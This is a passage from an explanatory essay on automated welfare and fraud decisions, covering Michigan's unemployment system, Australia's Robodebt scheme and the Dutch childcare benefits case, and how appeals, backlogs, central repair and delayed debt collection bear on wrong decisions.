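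People the program wrongly decides against also lose the usual remedy of trying again. Someone who gets a careless official can reapply and will probably get a better one, but the program will give the same answer if the data is the same. Officials can repeat each other's mistakes too, because they share training, instructions and prejudices, as Michigan's investigators did, but they are less likely than a single program to misread the same sentence in the same way every time.

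Automated systems can also do harm by making wrong decisions faster than tribunals can hear appeals. In Michigan the rate of suspected fraud rose fivefold in a single year, and the hearing system fell behind. Suppose that each year a program issues 40,000 wrong demands and a tribunal can hear 5,000 appeals. If 10 percent of the recipients appeal, the tribunal can hear all 4,000 cases. If the agency writes clearer letters and 30 percent appeal, the tribunal gets 12,000 cases and its backlog grows by 7,000 a year. The lack of a backlog may therefore be a sign that people don't know they can appeal.

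### Whether a shared fault is easier to repair

Defenders of automation can argue that a repeated fault in a program is easier to find and fix than thousands of unrelated mistakes by staff. An agency that discovers such a fault can search its records for everyone affected and pay them back without waiting for complaints, which it could not do for the separate errors of a hundred caseworkers.

Robodebt partly supports this reply. After the government backed down, it cancelled the averaged debts and promised refunds to about 381,000 people, most of whom could never have brought their own case. Michigan likewise reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed.

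But someone has to discover the fault and be willing to act on it. Michigan had plenty of warning by 2014, when judges were already throwing out cases. One judge said the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the method for everyone else.

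An outside check also failed in April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the government resumed it after a pause. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not think there was enough admissible evidence to prosecute. Officials had presented the scheme to ministers as a way to save money, so admitting the fault meant giving up the savings.

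The delay was harmful because the system never stopped producing debts for long. Over its 52 months, it created unlawful debts for an average of about 8,300 people a month.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would help a single appeal expose a wider fault. It said that the department should have a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal should publish those rulings. It also recommended that agencies release the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

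Wrong decisions are easiest to correct centrally when a faulty rule caused them. Australia could search for debts that relied on averaging, but the Dutch authorities had no equivalent search. To undo the effects of a biased risk score, they would have to work out which parents would have escaped attention under a fair one, and what officials would then have decided. Repair also seldom goes beyond returning money. A refund does not return a child from foster care or undo a bankruptcy, and Gilman describes people in Michigan who lost job offers because a fraud finding appeared in a background check.

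Agencies can limit the damage from wrong decisions by collecting later. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that officials not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it. Many Robodebt recipients took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay. Waiting would have spared those who disputed their debts, but it doesn't help someone who never saw the letter. An agency would also need to confirm that a person knows about a debt before taking their tax refund or part of their wages.
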